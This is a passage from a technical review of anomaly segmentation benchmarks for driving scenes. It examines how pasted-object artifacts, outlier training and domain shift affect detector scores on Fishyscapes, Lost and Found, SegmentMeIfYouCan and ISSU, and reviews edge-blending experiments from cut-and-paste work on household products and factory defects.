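| Embedding density, minimum over layers | 78.9 | 41.9 | 62.1 | 4.3 |
| Embedding density, one layer | 61.2 | 30.4 | 40.9 | 3.0 |
| Nearest neighbors | 50.4 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 3.5 |
| Void classifier | 52.9 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 10.3 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 52.1 | 54.7 | 48.7 | 9.8 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 27.7 | 43.6 | 31.3 | 34.3 |
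| Softmax entropy | 23.6 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| Random scores | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Between March and June, the minimum-over-layers detector lost 37 points and its FPR95 rose from 9.3% to 47.1%. The void classifier gained about four points. All five embedding scores that Blum and colleagues tested fell, while the six other scores rose, two of them only slightly.

The objects also changed between the editions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the processing. But if the June objects had just been harder to recognize, the void classifier and Bayesian DeepLab should have done worse too. A better explanation is that the March objects were too sharp or had the wrong colors for a Cityscapes photograph, which made their embeddings improbable. The new blur may also have removed real detail that helped identify the objects as unfamiliar, so the artifacts may not account for all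 37 points.

None of these detectors had trained on pasted objects, so a shortcut learned from pasted training data can't explain the fall. An embedding detector reacts to anything rare in Cityscapes, including an oddly crisp patch. The comparison suggests that paste artifacts can add a great deal to a test score even when nothing in training taught the detector to look for them. Training with AnomalyMix could teach a detector to do so, but that method appeared two years later and was not part of this comparison.

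### Real photographs as a check

Blum and colleagues took the third part of the benchmark from Lost and Found. Its objects are real rather than pasted in, so it can reveal detectors that react to the editing. Lost and Found originally had labels only for the road and the hazards. Blum and colleagues labeled the rest of each scene, which lets the benchmark count false alarms on buildings and trees. This part has 275 test images and 100 public validation images from other locations.

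The embedding detector's AP is 62.1% on Static but 4.3% on the real images. This looks like the failure the real images were meant to expose, but Blum and colleagues offer two other explanations. Many of the objects are tiny, and the scenes look different from those in Cityscapes. The camera set-up is the same, but the images show small residential streets, industrial areas and large parking lots.

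Tiny objects make unknown pixels rare, which lowers AP. For example, a detector that catches half the unknown pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the known ones has about 56% precision if 2.5% of the pixels are unknown, as in Static, but only 13% if 0.3% are, as in Lost and Found.

FPR95 doesn't depend on how rare the unknown pixels are, so it helps to tell the explanations apart. The void classifier's FPR95 is almost the same on Static (19.4%) and Lost and Found (22.1%), so rarity may account for most of its fall in AP. The embedding detector's FPR95 worsens from 17.4% to 47.2%, so something besides rarity makes the real images harder for it. But Bayesian DeepLab also gets much worse, from 15.5% to 38.5%, even though it had shown no sign of benefiting from the March artifacts. The unfamiliar streets may be the cause for both.

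Later results support that reading. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues tested an embedding-density detector on two selections from Lost and Found. Its AP was 8.9% on the Fishyscapes validation images, where the whole scene is scored, and 61.7% on the NoKnown selection, where only the road is scored. Unknown pixels are about three times as common in the second selection, which tends to raise AP, but FPR95 also fell, from 42.2% to 10.4%. The comparison is rough because the images differ. Still, the detector evidently finds many real objects on the road, since one that reacted only to pasting could not have reached 61.7%. False alarms elsewhere in the scene probably explain much of its low score on Fishyscapes.

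A method's ranking on pasted objects is a poor guide to its ranking on real images. The embedding detector ranks first among the eleven scores on Static but fifth on Lost and Found. Dirichlet DeepLab ranks seventh on Static but first on Lost and Found, by a wide margin.

### Pasted cars as a control

*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, in describing its own test sets, credits Fishyscapes with the idea of inserting familiar objects too, so that a detector can't succeed by separating synthetic from real. The organizers did not introduce this control until the January 2020 edition of Fishyscapes Web.

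Fishyscapes uses cars, people, trucks, buses, trains and bicycles cut out of the Cityscapes training images, excluding any that were partly hidden. Each test image is randomly assigned either an unknown object or one of these familiar ones to be pasted in. The familiar objects count as known, so a detector that flags them loses precision.

Suppose half the images get a familiar object instead of an unfamiliar one, and both kinds cover the same number of pixels. If a detector marked exactly the pasted pixels, only half of them would be outliers, so its AP would drop from 100% to 50%. Its FPR95 would barely rise, because the familiar pasted objects would make up only about 1.3% of the known pixels.

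The organizers reported that adding these objects had no effect on the embedding detectors. They concluded that the detectors had been responding to blending artifacts in the March 2019 edition and that the better blending in June had apparently fixed this. Their evidence is each edition's overall AP, plotted over time, rather than the scores of the pasted cars. The objects changed between editions, and the share of unknown pixels changed when the control was added, so a moderate reaction to the cars could have gone unnoticed.

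The control also leaves out some artifacts. Unlike the unknown objects, the cars have no foreign camera style and are not randomly placed or color-matched. Because they come from the training images, a network trained on Cityscapes has already seen these same cars labeled "car" and may recognize them confidently enough to ignore a slightly odd outline.

### Paste-trained detectors on pasted tests

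A test like Static is circular for a detector trained on pasted objects, because the unknown pixels are exactly the pasted ones in both training and testing. The public code for the validation images, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fishyscapes*, represents each pasted object as a set of changes to the original photograph and labels a pixel unknown if any of its color values changed.

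The following table compares two imaginary detectors. One perfectly marks unknown objects and the other perfectly marks pasted pixels, giving every other pixel the same low score. The middle row assumes equal amounts of familiar and unknown pasted material.

| Test | AP of the unknown-object detector | AP of the paste detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted unknown objects only | 100% | 100% |
| Pasted unknown and familiar objects | 100% | 50% |
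| Real objects, as in Lost and Found | 100% | 0.3% |

A high score on a test set made by pasting doesn't show whether a paste-trained detector has learned to recognize unknown objects or only signs of pasting. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes out of their 2025 survey for this reason. They write that the overlaid objects in Fishyscapes Static "resemble the process of outlier exposure" and that models may overfit to their synthetic nature instead of generalizing to real unknown objects. They used the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and the NoKnown selection of Lost and Found instead.

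Static blends its pasted objects into the scene, whereas AnomalyMix uses a hard cut, so a detector that relied only on a jump in color at the outline might miss a blended object. But other artifacts, such as the missing shadow, remain after blending.

The training and test classes can also overlap. All twelve Pascal classes in Static are also COCO classes, so a detector trained on pasted COCO objects may have seen many dogs and sofas labeled as unknown. It could then score well by recognizing dogs rather than by reacting to artifacts or detecting unfamiliar objects. Tian and colleagues removed the test classes from the training material for PEBAL, which solves this problem but doesn't prevent a detector from reacting to artifacts.

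Bevandić and colleagues trained an early outlier head on ImageNet pictures pasted into street scenes. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) reports its AP as 84.0% on Static, where the objects are pasted, and 30.9% on Lost and Found. PEBAL also does much better on the pasted objects. A detector that partly relies on artifacts would be expected to show this gap, but detectors that never trained on pasted objects have an even larger relative gap, so the gap alone doesn't establish that pasting in training causes it.

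The gap has since become very small for some detectors. *OoDDINO* (2025), which uses the paste-trained RPL detector as its baseline, reports an AP of 95.3% on Static and 93.1% on Lost and Found. The Static score alone would not rule out that the detector is just very good at detecting pasting, but pasting artifacts can't produce the Lost and Found score.

### The case for edited tests

Pasted test images still have an advantage over real ones. The backgrounds in Static come from Cityscapes, so a detector trained on Cityscapes can't fail because the street looks unfamiliar. De Jorge and colleagues argue that a change of camera or place raises the anomaly scores of ordinary pixels, which makes a detector look worse at finding unknown objects than it is. They expect vehicles to operate mostly in areas that are well represented in the training data, and conclude that a test of the risk from unknown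 objects should have no domain shift. They rate Static as good on this point but bad on realism, and made their own test sets by inpainting to achieve both.

That argument seems too strong for a car that has to drive in snow or in another country, but it is useful for research. If a detector fails on a sheep pasted into a familiar street, researchers can rule out the street as the cause.

Pasting also lets researchers choose the objects. Chan and colleagues count only seven kinds of object in the Fishyscapes validation images from Lost and Found, photographed in twelve scenes. Collecting more means putting things on a road, photographing them and outlining them by hand. A program can paste one object into many streets or many objects into one street, and each object already has an outline. Chan and colleagues, who include Blum, nevertheless call such images "not realistic" and built SegmentMeIfYouCan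 entirely from real photographs.

The pytorch-ood library offers the public validation images in three versions, described as "not blended", "slightly blended" and "well blended". A detector's score may depend on the version, which makes validation scores harder to compare between papers. If the three versions contain the same objects in the same places, running one paste-trained detector on all of them would show how much its score depends on the blending. The comparison of March and June is harder to interpret because the objects changed too.

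## Results on real road obstacles, with and without outlier training

PEBAL, which trains on COCO objects pasted with AnomalyMix, does much worse on real objects than on pasted ones. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that its AP on test images is 92.4% on Fishyscapes Static, 44.2% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and 5.0% on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Of these, only Static has pasted objects, so PEBAL seems to have learned to recognize pasting.

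Other detectors trained on outliers show a different pattern. The table gives their AP on test images, in percent. Mask2Anomaly is Rai and colleagues' own detector, and "maximized entropy" is the whole-image method of Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk.

| Detector | Outliers in training | Static (pasted) | Lost and Found (real) | Obstacle track (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | Pasted COCO objects | 92.4 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
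| Mask2Anomaly | Pasted COCO objects | 95.2 | 46.0 | 93.3 |
| DenseHybrid | Pasted ADE20K objects | 80.2 | 47.1 | 87.1 |
| Maximized entropy | Whole COCO photographs | 86.6 | 30.0 | 85.1 |

All four detectors score much lower on Lost and Found than on Static, partly because unknown pixels are roughly nine times rarer in Lost and Found. On the obstacle track, only PEBAL fails. Mask2Anomaly also trains on AnomalyMix images, so training on pasted objects can't be enough on its own to cause PEBAL's result. Maximized entropy reaches 86.6% on Static without training on any pasted objects, so a high score on Static doesn't prove that a detector has learned to spot pasting.

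### Why PEBAL fails on the obstacle track

Object size explains little of the drop from 44% to 5%. According to Chan and colleagues, the average obstacle in their track covers 0.10% of the image. The average object in the Fishyscapes validation images from Lost and Found covers 0.13%. Unknown pixels make up about 0.3% of the scored pixels in both sets, so rarity doesn't explain the drop either.

PEBAL covers real obstacles somewhat better than maximum softmax, which needs no outlier training, but it also marks a lot of empty road. Shoeb and colleagues measure how well the predicted regions cover each obstacle, and PEBAL averages 29.9% against 19.7% for maximum softmax. They also measure how much of each predicted region lies on an obstacle, and here PEBAL averages 7.6% against 15.9%. PEBAL's AP of 5% means that, over much of the precision-recall curve, it flags roughly 19 road pixels for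 every obstacle pixel. A detector that responded only to pasting should have missed the obstacles instead.

Unfamiliar roads could easily cause such false alarms. The obstacle track includes snow, night scenes and road surfaces that Cityscapes lacks, and Chan and colleagues blame this domain shift for the poor results of detectors based on Cityscapes statistics. The clearest case is embedding density, whose AP drops from 61.7% on the Lost and Found NoKnown test images to 0.8% on the obstacle track. At the most lenient overlap setting, it found 243 of the 388 obstacles but also produced almost 11,000 false regions, about 34 per image. So a detector can fail as badly as PEBAL without training on pasted objects.

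Domain shift is the best explanation, but it doesn't rule out pasting as a contributing cause. The border of a snow patch or a wet stain may resemble the outline of a pasted object, and a network that had learned to detect such outlines would then raise false alarms on these roads. Maximized entropy used the same type of network as PEBAL and outliers from the same dataset, yet it coped with the unfamiliar roads. However, the two methods differ in too many other ways to identify the cause.

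*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* lists an AP of 96.9% for RPL and 10.5% for PEBAL on the 30 validation images of the obstacle track. Both methods train with pasted COCO objects, but RPL also trains on complete COCO photographs, and this may have taught it to tolerate unfamiliar backgrounds.

DenseHybrid's good result may also be partly due to extra training data. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) point out in *RbA* that its developers fine-tuned different models for different benchmarks and used several datasets. SegmentMeIfYouCan's rules allow this, so the ranking compares whole systems, each with its own network and data, and can't show what pasting contributes.

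### RbA with and without pasted outliers

A better test is to train one detector both ways. Nayal and colleagues did this with RbA, short for "rejected by all". It builds on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes regions and classifies each region as a whole instead of classifying every pixel separately. Each proposal $n$ comes from a learned "query" and has a mask $M_n$, which says how strongly each pixel belongs to the region, and a probability $P_n(k)$ for each class $k$. The votes for class $k$ at a pixel, and the anomaly score, are

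$$L_k = \sum_n P_n(k)\,M_n, \qquad s = -\sum_k \tanh(L_k)$$

Nayal and colleagues found that each query tends to specialize in one class. When they switched off all queries except the one specialized in a given class, accuracy hardly changed for most classes but dropped for rare ones such as trains and buses. The network therefore behaves much like a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers, and an unknown object is one that all of them reject.

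RbA handles ordinary boundaries well. A pixel with no votes scores 0 under both RbA and the maximum logit score, and more familiar pixels score lower. Suppose a pixel inside the road gets one vote of 1, while a pixel on the border between road and sidewalk gets two votes of 0.5. The maximum logit score is −1 for the road pixel and −0.5 for the border pixel, which places the border halfway to unknown. The RbA scores are about −0.76 and −0.92, so the border counts as more familiar than the road. Much of the noise in older detectors came from such borders, and RbA suppresses it before any outlier training.

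For the outlier-trained version, Nayal and colleagues pasted COCO objects into Cityscapes with a modified AnomalyMix and trained the network to lower its votes on those objects. They updated only the last layers, which hold 0.21% of the parameters.

On the test images of the obstacle track, Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 87.9% for RbA trained without outliers and 95.1% for RbA trained with them. FPR95 falls from 3.33% to 0.08%, which matters more than the seven-point gain in AP suggests. Because so few pixels on the road belong to obstacles, this drop raises precision at 95% recall from about 8% to nearly 80%. What RbA learned from the outliers therefore carries over to real obstacles.

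Outlier training also helps when the whole scene is scored, not only the road. On the Lost and Found validation images of Fishyscapes, which are scored this way, it raised RbA's AP from 61.0% to 70.8%. On the Static validation set, which uses pasted objects, AP rose from 59.1% to 75.5%. The larger gain on pasted objects would be expected if RbA had also learned some paste artifacts, but the comparison is weak because the two sets differ in many other ways. The gain was largest on the obstacle track when measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score, at about 60% compared with 40% on Static.

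Mask2Anomaly benefited more. On the Lost and Found validation images, Rai and colleagues report an AP of 32.4% with their changes to the network's attention mechanism but no outlier training. Training on pasted COCO objects raised AP to 69.0% but lowered FPR95 only slightly, from 26.0% to 24.1%. A final step, which removes anomalies from regions such as sky and vegetation, brought FPR95 down to 9.5%.

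Nayal and colleagues write that outlier training does not degrade segmentation of the known classes, but Shoeb and colleagues repeated the training and measured a loss of 2.5 points of mIoU for RbA and 1.6 for maximized entropy. That loss could outweigh the gain in obstacle detection, since a vehicle encounters cars and pedestrians all day but an obstacle such as a lost mattress perhaps once a year.

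### Outlier training without pasted edges

Maximized entropy reaches an AP of 85.1% on the test images of the obstacle track, so outlier training can work on real obstacles, which have no pasted edges. The model could still use COCO's camera style as a shortcut during training, but this would help little in the test because each obstacle appears in the same photograph as the road around it.

However, that score has no matching result for the same network trained without outliers. Shoeb and colleagues report both results for a newer network. They attached a segmentation decoder to DINOv2, a large image encoder pretrained without labels on a huge, varied set of photographs. They then trained the network on Cityscapes and scored it before and after entropy training with COCO outliers. The table shows AP and FPR95 in percent on the test images.

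| Score | Obstacle track, AP | FPR95 | Lost and Found NoKnown, AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, no outliers | 42.7 | 4.3 | 60.2 | 12.9 |
| Entropy, no outliers | 42.7 | 4.3 | 36.9 | 14.9 |
| Entropy, trained with COCO outliers | 81.5 | 1.0 | 85.4 | 1.2 |

Outlier training nearly doubled AP on the obstacle track and more than doubled the entropy score's AP on Lost and Found. It also lowered mIoU on the known classes by about two points. Two of the scores have the same value of 42.7%, which is odd because they differ by 23 points on Lost and Found. One of the matching values may be a copying error, but the improvement on Lost and Found is so large that it would still be convincing.

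A strong pretrained encoder may help in several ways. Training an encoder only to separate 19 street classes does little to make it distinguish a crate from a patch of dark asphalt. DINOv2 was trained on far more varied images, so its features probably distinguish the two already. Outlier training then only has to teach the model to assign low confidence to unfamiliar features, and the model may rely less on paste artifacts. Snow or a new camera should also affect such an encoder less. These explanations are plausible but untested, since the experiment didn't vary the encoder.

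In a comparison of encoders for UEM, another detector in the survey, DINOv2 features gave a better model of unknown objects than features from Swin, which learned from labeled images, or CLIP, which learned from images with captions. UEM trains with outliers in a separate module, so the segmentation of known classes stays unchanged. It reaches an AP of 94.4% on the obstacle test images.

Still, strong results don't require DINOv2. Maximized entropy with its older network scored 85.1% on the obstacle track, slightly above the DINOv2 version's 81.5%, though the older entry also used a post-processing step that removes false alarms. Using a large encoder also makes it less clear which objects count as unknown. The obstacles include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, which are outside the list of 19 classes but very likely appeared in DINOv2's training photographs.

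### PixOOD and the case for using no outliers

If outlier training can teach a model a shortcut, the simplest remedy is to omit that training. In *PixOOD*, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024) describe a detector that models only the known classes and is trained without examples of unknown objects. They argue that this avoids the biases of training on chosen anomalies.

PixOOD uses DINOv2 to turn each small patch of the image into a list of features. Patches of the same class vary widely, since road can mean dry asphalt, cobblestones or a shadow, so PixOOD summarizes each class with a set of representative points, which it learns gradually during training. It then places each patch in a two-dimensional space for the class and learns a boundary in that space between known and unknown.

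On the test images of Lost and Found NoKnown, PixOOD, which trains without outliers, has the highest AP in Shoeb and colleagues' ranking, at 85.1%. The best outlier-trained detectors there are LR (83.7%), UEM (81.0%) and RbA (79.3%). But Shoeb and colleagues' own DINOv2 network, which they list separately, reached 85.4% after outlier training, with an FPR95 of 1.2% against PixOOD's 4.5%. PixOOD's lead over the other detectors may therefore come as much from its encoder as from training without outliers.

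On the obstacle track, PixOOD scores 88.9%, and six outlier-trained detectors score higher. RbA leads with 95.1%, followed by UEM, Mask2Anomaly, UNO, EAM and LR, all between 92% and 94.4%. RbA, Mask2Anomaly, UNO and EAM build on Mask2Former. The DINOv2 network with COCO outliers scores lower than PixOOD on this track, at 81.5%.

AP also does not reflect some large differences between these detectors. LR has the second-highest AP on Lost and Found but an FPR95 of 100%. It scores segments proposed by a general segmentation model, so it misses any object that the model doesn't propose. If it misses more than 5% of the unknown pixels this way, only a threshold that flags the whole road can catch 95% of them.

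Shoeb and colleagues also worry that a detector trained with outliers may overfit to the objects it has seen. They note that methods use different outlier datasets and that few studies examine how this choice affects the results. The obstacle track has 31 types of object and Lost and Found NoKnown has seven, which is too few to show how well a detector generalizes to the full range of things that fall onto roads.

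### The same detectors on Indian roads

In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of outlier training from the effect of domain shift. Their dataset, ISSU, has 3,436 training images from Indian roads and 980 test images, collected in the same way, that contain real unknown objects such as tires, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes. The test streets therefore resemble the training images of a detector trained on ISSU, but not those of one trained on Cityscapes. Some of the researchers had developed detectors that were part of the comparison, including PixOOD, EAM and UNO.

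The table gives AP in percent on the test images.

| Detector | Outliers | Road only, trained on ISSU | Road only, trained on Cityscapes | Whole scene, trained on ISSU | Whole scene, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | No | 92.7 | 62.4 | 75.7 | 43.3 |
| RbA | Yes | 95.8 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 56.4 |
| UNO | Yes | 94.0 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 55.5 |
| PixOOD | No | 93.1 | 92.3 | 20.3 | 11.4 |

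Outlier training raised RbA's AP by about three points on familiar streets and about 13 on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that much of the benefit on the obstacle track, whose roads also differ from those in Cityscapes, may come from helping the model cope with domain shift. Domain shift remained a problem even with outlier training, as the RbA trained on Cityscapes still had an FPR95 of 68.9% on the road, compared with 1.7% for the version trained on data from India.

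A change of country barely affects PixOOD when only the road is scored. Roads look fairly similar everywhere, and a good model of the road is enough to detect most objects lying on it. When the whole scene is scored, including crowds, shops and cluttered roadsides, PixOOD raises so many false alarms that its AP falls to 20.3%, even after training on ISSU. PixOOD's high scores without outlier training on Lost and Found and the obstacle track depend on scoring only the road.

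Laskar and colleagues also tested PEBAL with a Mask2Former network trained on ISSU. On the road, its AP was 92.3% without outlier data and 92.5% with it, while FPR95 fell from 3.4% to 1.9%. A network trained with PEBAL can therefore detect real obstacles very well. PEBAL's 5.0% on the obstacle track came from a different network and different streets, so this result doesn't show which of the two caused that failure.

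Whether outlier training helped depends on the metric. In the whole scene, outlier data lowered PEBAL's AP from 69.9% to 64.5% but also lowered its FPR95 from 9.2% to 4.4%. The hardest objects apparently became easier to separate from the background, while more known pixels got very high scores. The size of the improvement also depends on lighting and weather. RbA's FPR95 fell from 73.4% to 3.9% in the whole scene, but only from 5.6% to 3.4% on daylight images alone, which exclude those taken at night, at dawn or in rain or fog.

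Object size had a clearer effect in Laskar and colleagues' comparison than in the comparison of PEBAL's scores. They used an object-level F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of predicted regions that are correct. PixOOD did better on small objects, scoring 43.6% against 32.7% for the outlier-trained RbA, while RbA did better on large ones, scoring 71.4% against 51.2%. RbA classifies whole regions, which helps with large objects but can miss small ones.

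### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often report validation scores, which can be much higher than test scores. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 69.4% on the 100 validation images and 46.0% on the test images, while DenseHybrid has 69.8% and 47.1%. Maximized entropy scores 94.1% on the obstacle track's validation images and 85.1% on its test images.

The most striking recent result, the 93.1% that *OoDDINO* reports on Lost and Found, should be compared with validation scores rather than test scores, because the PEBAL, RPL and DenseHybrid scores listed beside it match those methods' validation results. It is still far above the 70.6% of its baseline, RPL.

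Detectors that need neither outliers nor retraining have also improved. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* uses an ordinary Mask2Former trained on Cityscapes. The method draws a polygon around the road and finds gaps that the network did not label as road. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then compares each gap with the 19 known classes. If CLIP's confidence is below 80% for every class, the gap counts as an unknown object.

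On the Lost and Found validation images, this method has an AP of 67.4%. Adding text prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road" raises the AP to 75.0%, above the 70.8% for RbA, which was trained with outliers, but well below OoDDINO. On the obstacle track's validation images it reaches 93.2%, compared with 96.9% for RPL. On Static it reaches only 65.4%, while PEBAL and RPL both exceed 92%.

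The method does not train on pasted outliers, so it cannot learn a shortcut from them, but it still depends on some prior knowledge of anomalies. Part of its score comes from four Mask2Former queries that earlier researchers chose because the queries responded to anomalous objects.

Not every training-free detector does so well. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports an AP of 50.0% for its own method on RoadAnomaly, which has no separate validation and test split. The method has a higher AP than PEBAL (45.1%) but a worse FPR95, at 61.6% against 44.6%. In the same comparison, AP is 71.6% for RPL, 85.6% for cDNP, which the paper also classes as training-free, and 95.2% for OoDDINO, the highest listed.

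Other researchers keep the outliers but try to correct for their weaknesses. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) models how uncertain the detector should be, because the features of stand-in outliers don't match those of real unknown objects. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) show in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* that RbA can mark only part of a damaged tire and raise false alarms on roadside vegetation. They feed RbA's anomaly scores into a general segmentation model to recover the object's full shape, and use the location of the road to suppress alarms elsewhere.

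## Experiments on the edges of pasted objects

Detectors trained on pasted objects can find real obstacles, but they might do better if the pasted objects had less conspicuous edges. Most tests of this idea come from work on household products and factory defects rather than driving. In these tests, researchers changed the edges, retrained the network and tested it on real images.

### How a network can use an edge

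A convolutional network computes its first features with small filters that combine neighboring pixels. A filter can measure how abrupt an edge is by adding the two outer pixels in a row of three and subtracting twice the middle one. Where asphalt with a red value of 90 meets a pasted object with a red value of 160, this filter's strongest response is 70. If a lens had spread the same change over several pixels (90, 95, 110, 140, 155, 160), the strongest response would be 15. The network therefore needs only three weights to distinguish a hard cut from a soft outline, but many layers to recognize that an object fits none of 19 classes.

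Remez, Huang and Brown (2018), in *Learning to Segment via Cut-and-Paste*, saw a similar effect in a network trained to detect pasting. One network outlines an object, a program pastes the outlined pixels somewhere else, and a second network classifies the result as real or pasted. The first network learns to draw better outlines by fooling the second. When they pasted at twice the resolution of the predicted outline, the outline's pixel accuracy fell from 71% to 66%. They suspect that the second network had started to detect the blur left by the coarse outline, which would mean that soft edges can reveal pasting as well as hard ones.

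The cue left by pasting is the hard edge around the object, but the training labels mark the whole object as unknown. To use this cue at the center of a pasted suitcase of 60 by 80 pixels, a network must carry information 30 pixels from the nearest side. Each layer of 3-by-3 filters carries it only one pixel further, so this would take about 30 layers at full resolution. But networks shrink their feature maps, and on a grid whose cells each cover 8 by 8 pixels, four layers reach 32 pixels. A later layer can then combine a hard edge on the left with another on the right and mark everything between them as unknown.

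Some networks, such as Mask2Anomaly from Rai and colleagues, classify whole regions and don't need to carry the edge cue inward. If the edge changes a region's class scores, the anomaly score changes across the entire region. Leaving the rim out of the loss wouldn't prevent these effects, because the rim is still in the input and the network can use it to classify the interior.

### Household products

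In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) trained a detector to find particular products, such as one brand of rice, in photographs of kitchens. They made about 6,000 training images by cutting the products out of studio photographs and pasting them into photographs of indoor scenes. They tested the detector on real photographs of nine kitchens, which contained 11 of the products. Their metric was mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over the products. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

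They compared hard edges with two kinds of blending. Gaussian blending blurs the mask, so the pixels near the outline become mixtures of object and background. Poisson blending instead keeps the differences between neighboring pixels inside the object and adjusts their actual values to fit the surroundings. If $g$ is the object's image, $f^*$ the background and $\Omega$ the pasted region, the result $f$ solves

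$$\min_f \int_\Omega |\nabla f - \nabla g|^2 \quad \text{with } f = f^* \text{ on the border of } \Omega$$

Suppose one row of an object has red values of 160, 180, 170 and 160, and the asphalt on both sides has a value of 90. Matching the two ends to the asphalt shifts the whole row down by 70, to 90, 110, 100 and 90. This removes the jump at the edge, but also most of the object's contrast with the road. With a tight mask, a plain gray box on plain asphalt would become invisible.

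Kassel and Werman repeated the experiment in *DeePaste* (2021) and added a third method, which erases a narrow band on both sides of the outline and fills it in with an inpainting network. The table gives mAP in percent for both experiments.

| Edges in the training images | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Gaussian | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| Poisson | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| Inpainted band | – | 73.7 |
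| Several kinds, in different scenes | 72.4 | – |
| Several kinds, each scene repeated with each kind | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| The same, including the inpainted band | – | 77.8 |
| Each scene repeated, plus distractor objects | 76.2 | – |

The two teams' results agree to within a point on the four settings they both tested, which makes the pattern more convincing than either experiment alone. The inpainted band is the best evidence that the edge itself matters, because it raised mAP by 8.5 points over hard edges without changing the lighting, noise or size of the object's interior. The gain may come from removing the abrupt step at the edge or from removing bits of old background left by an inexact mask, but both are boundary cues.

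Poisson blending also removes the step, but detection was worse with it than with hard edges. In the 2017 experiment, AP fell from 57.7% to 20.7% for the rice, though it rose from 59.0% to 73.5% for a brand of popcorn. Kassel and Werman note that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object, which would explain some of the loss in detection performance.

Combining the 2017 blending methods worked better than using any one of them alone. Dwibedi and colleagues made three versions of each scene that differed only in how the products were blended in. The product's appearance helps a network in every version, while a feature that responds to one kind of edge helps in only some. But a network could learn to recognize every kind of edge, since each version contains some trace of pasting.

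Distractors are pasted products that the detector is not supposed to find. Because they have pasted edges too, an edge no longer means that a target is present. In the kitchen experiment, distractors added 2.5 points, though some of that gain may come from the extra clutter, which makes the training images more like real kitchens.

Overlap between products affected mAP more than edges did. Without products that partly cover one another, mAP fell 10.6 points, from 73.7% to 63.1%. The gap between hard edges and the repeated scenes was 7.8 points.

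### When blending makes no difference

Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, got similar results with and without Gaussian blending of the pasted objects' edges. They copied objects from one COCO photograph into another and trained a network to find and outline all of them. Pasting raised box AP from 48.5% to 50.0% for one of their networks.

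A likely reason is that their training images also contained real objects, with natural edges and the same labels. A network that relied only on cut edges would have missed all of these, which would have raised its training loss. In the kitchen experiments, every labeled product was pasted, so such a network would have missed nothing. AnomalyMix has the same weakness, because all of its unknown objects are pasted.

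Outlier training may encourage the shortcut even more than the kitchen task did. The kitchen detector still had to learn what the products look like, because a cut edge can show that a product is present but not whether it is rice or popcorn. A road detector only has to tell known from unknown, and in AnomalyMix images the edge alone is enough to do that.

### Factory defects

In industrial inspection, training images usually show only faultless products. In *CutPaste*, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) created stand-in defects by cutting a rectangle out of a normal image and pasting it back in a random place. They trained a network to tell the altered images from the originals. They then scored new products by how far the network's internal features were from those of normal products, rather than by the classifier's output.

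They tested the method on MVTec AD, a collection of real defects in 15 kinds of object and material, such as cracked bottles and stained carpets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen faultless one, so guessing gives 50%. The basic method reached 90.9%. Adding long, thin patches that resemble scratches, and treating them as a separate class, raised AUROC to 95.2%.

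An irregular edge is a useful signal for detecting defects because many defects are breaks in a regular surface. A crack interrupts smooth glass much as a pasted rectangle does, so a network that learns to detect the rectangle has learned part of the real task. But street scenes are full of normal breaks, such as the outlines of cars and windows.

A hard edge alone was not enough, however. When Li and colleagues filled the rectangle with plain gray or a random color instead of a patch of real surface, its edges were still hard and straight, but AUROC was only 71.3% with gray and 76.1% with a random color. The real surface probably worked better because it is harder to spot, which forces the network to learn more about how the normal surface continues.

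CutPaste was also poor at recognizing unfamiliar kinds of object. On CIFAR-10, with one class treated as normal and the other nine as anomalies, it reached an AUROC of 69.4%, while a network trained to predict image rotation reached 91.3%. On factory defects, CutPaste did better than the rotation network, which reached 73.1%. A sofa on the road is both an unfamiliar object and a break in the asphalt. A detector of irregularities could therefore do well when only the road is evaluated and still raise false alarms everywhere else in the scene. *Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes (2023)* applies a related idea to driving, using polygons cut from other street images.

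### Blended defects

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation*, argue that a network can detect conspicuous patches without learning what normal images look like. An earlier method averaged the pixels of two images inside a patch, which can leave a visible border. Their method, Poisson image interpolation, instead blends the patch using the Poisson equation.

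Schlüter, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*, also use Poisson blending but take patches from other places and resize them. They trained the same network on four kinds of synthetic defect and used its output directly as the anomaly score. The table gives AUROC in percent on MVTec AD.

| Stand-in defects | AUROC |
|---|---|
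| Averaged patches | 81.9 |
| Hard-edged patches, as in CutPaste | 84.5 |
| Poisson image interpolation | 88.9 |
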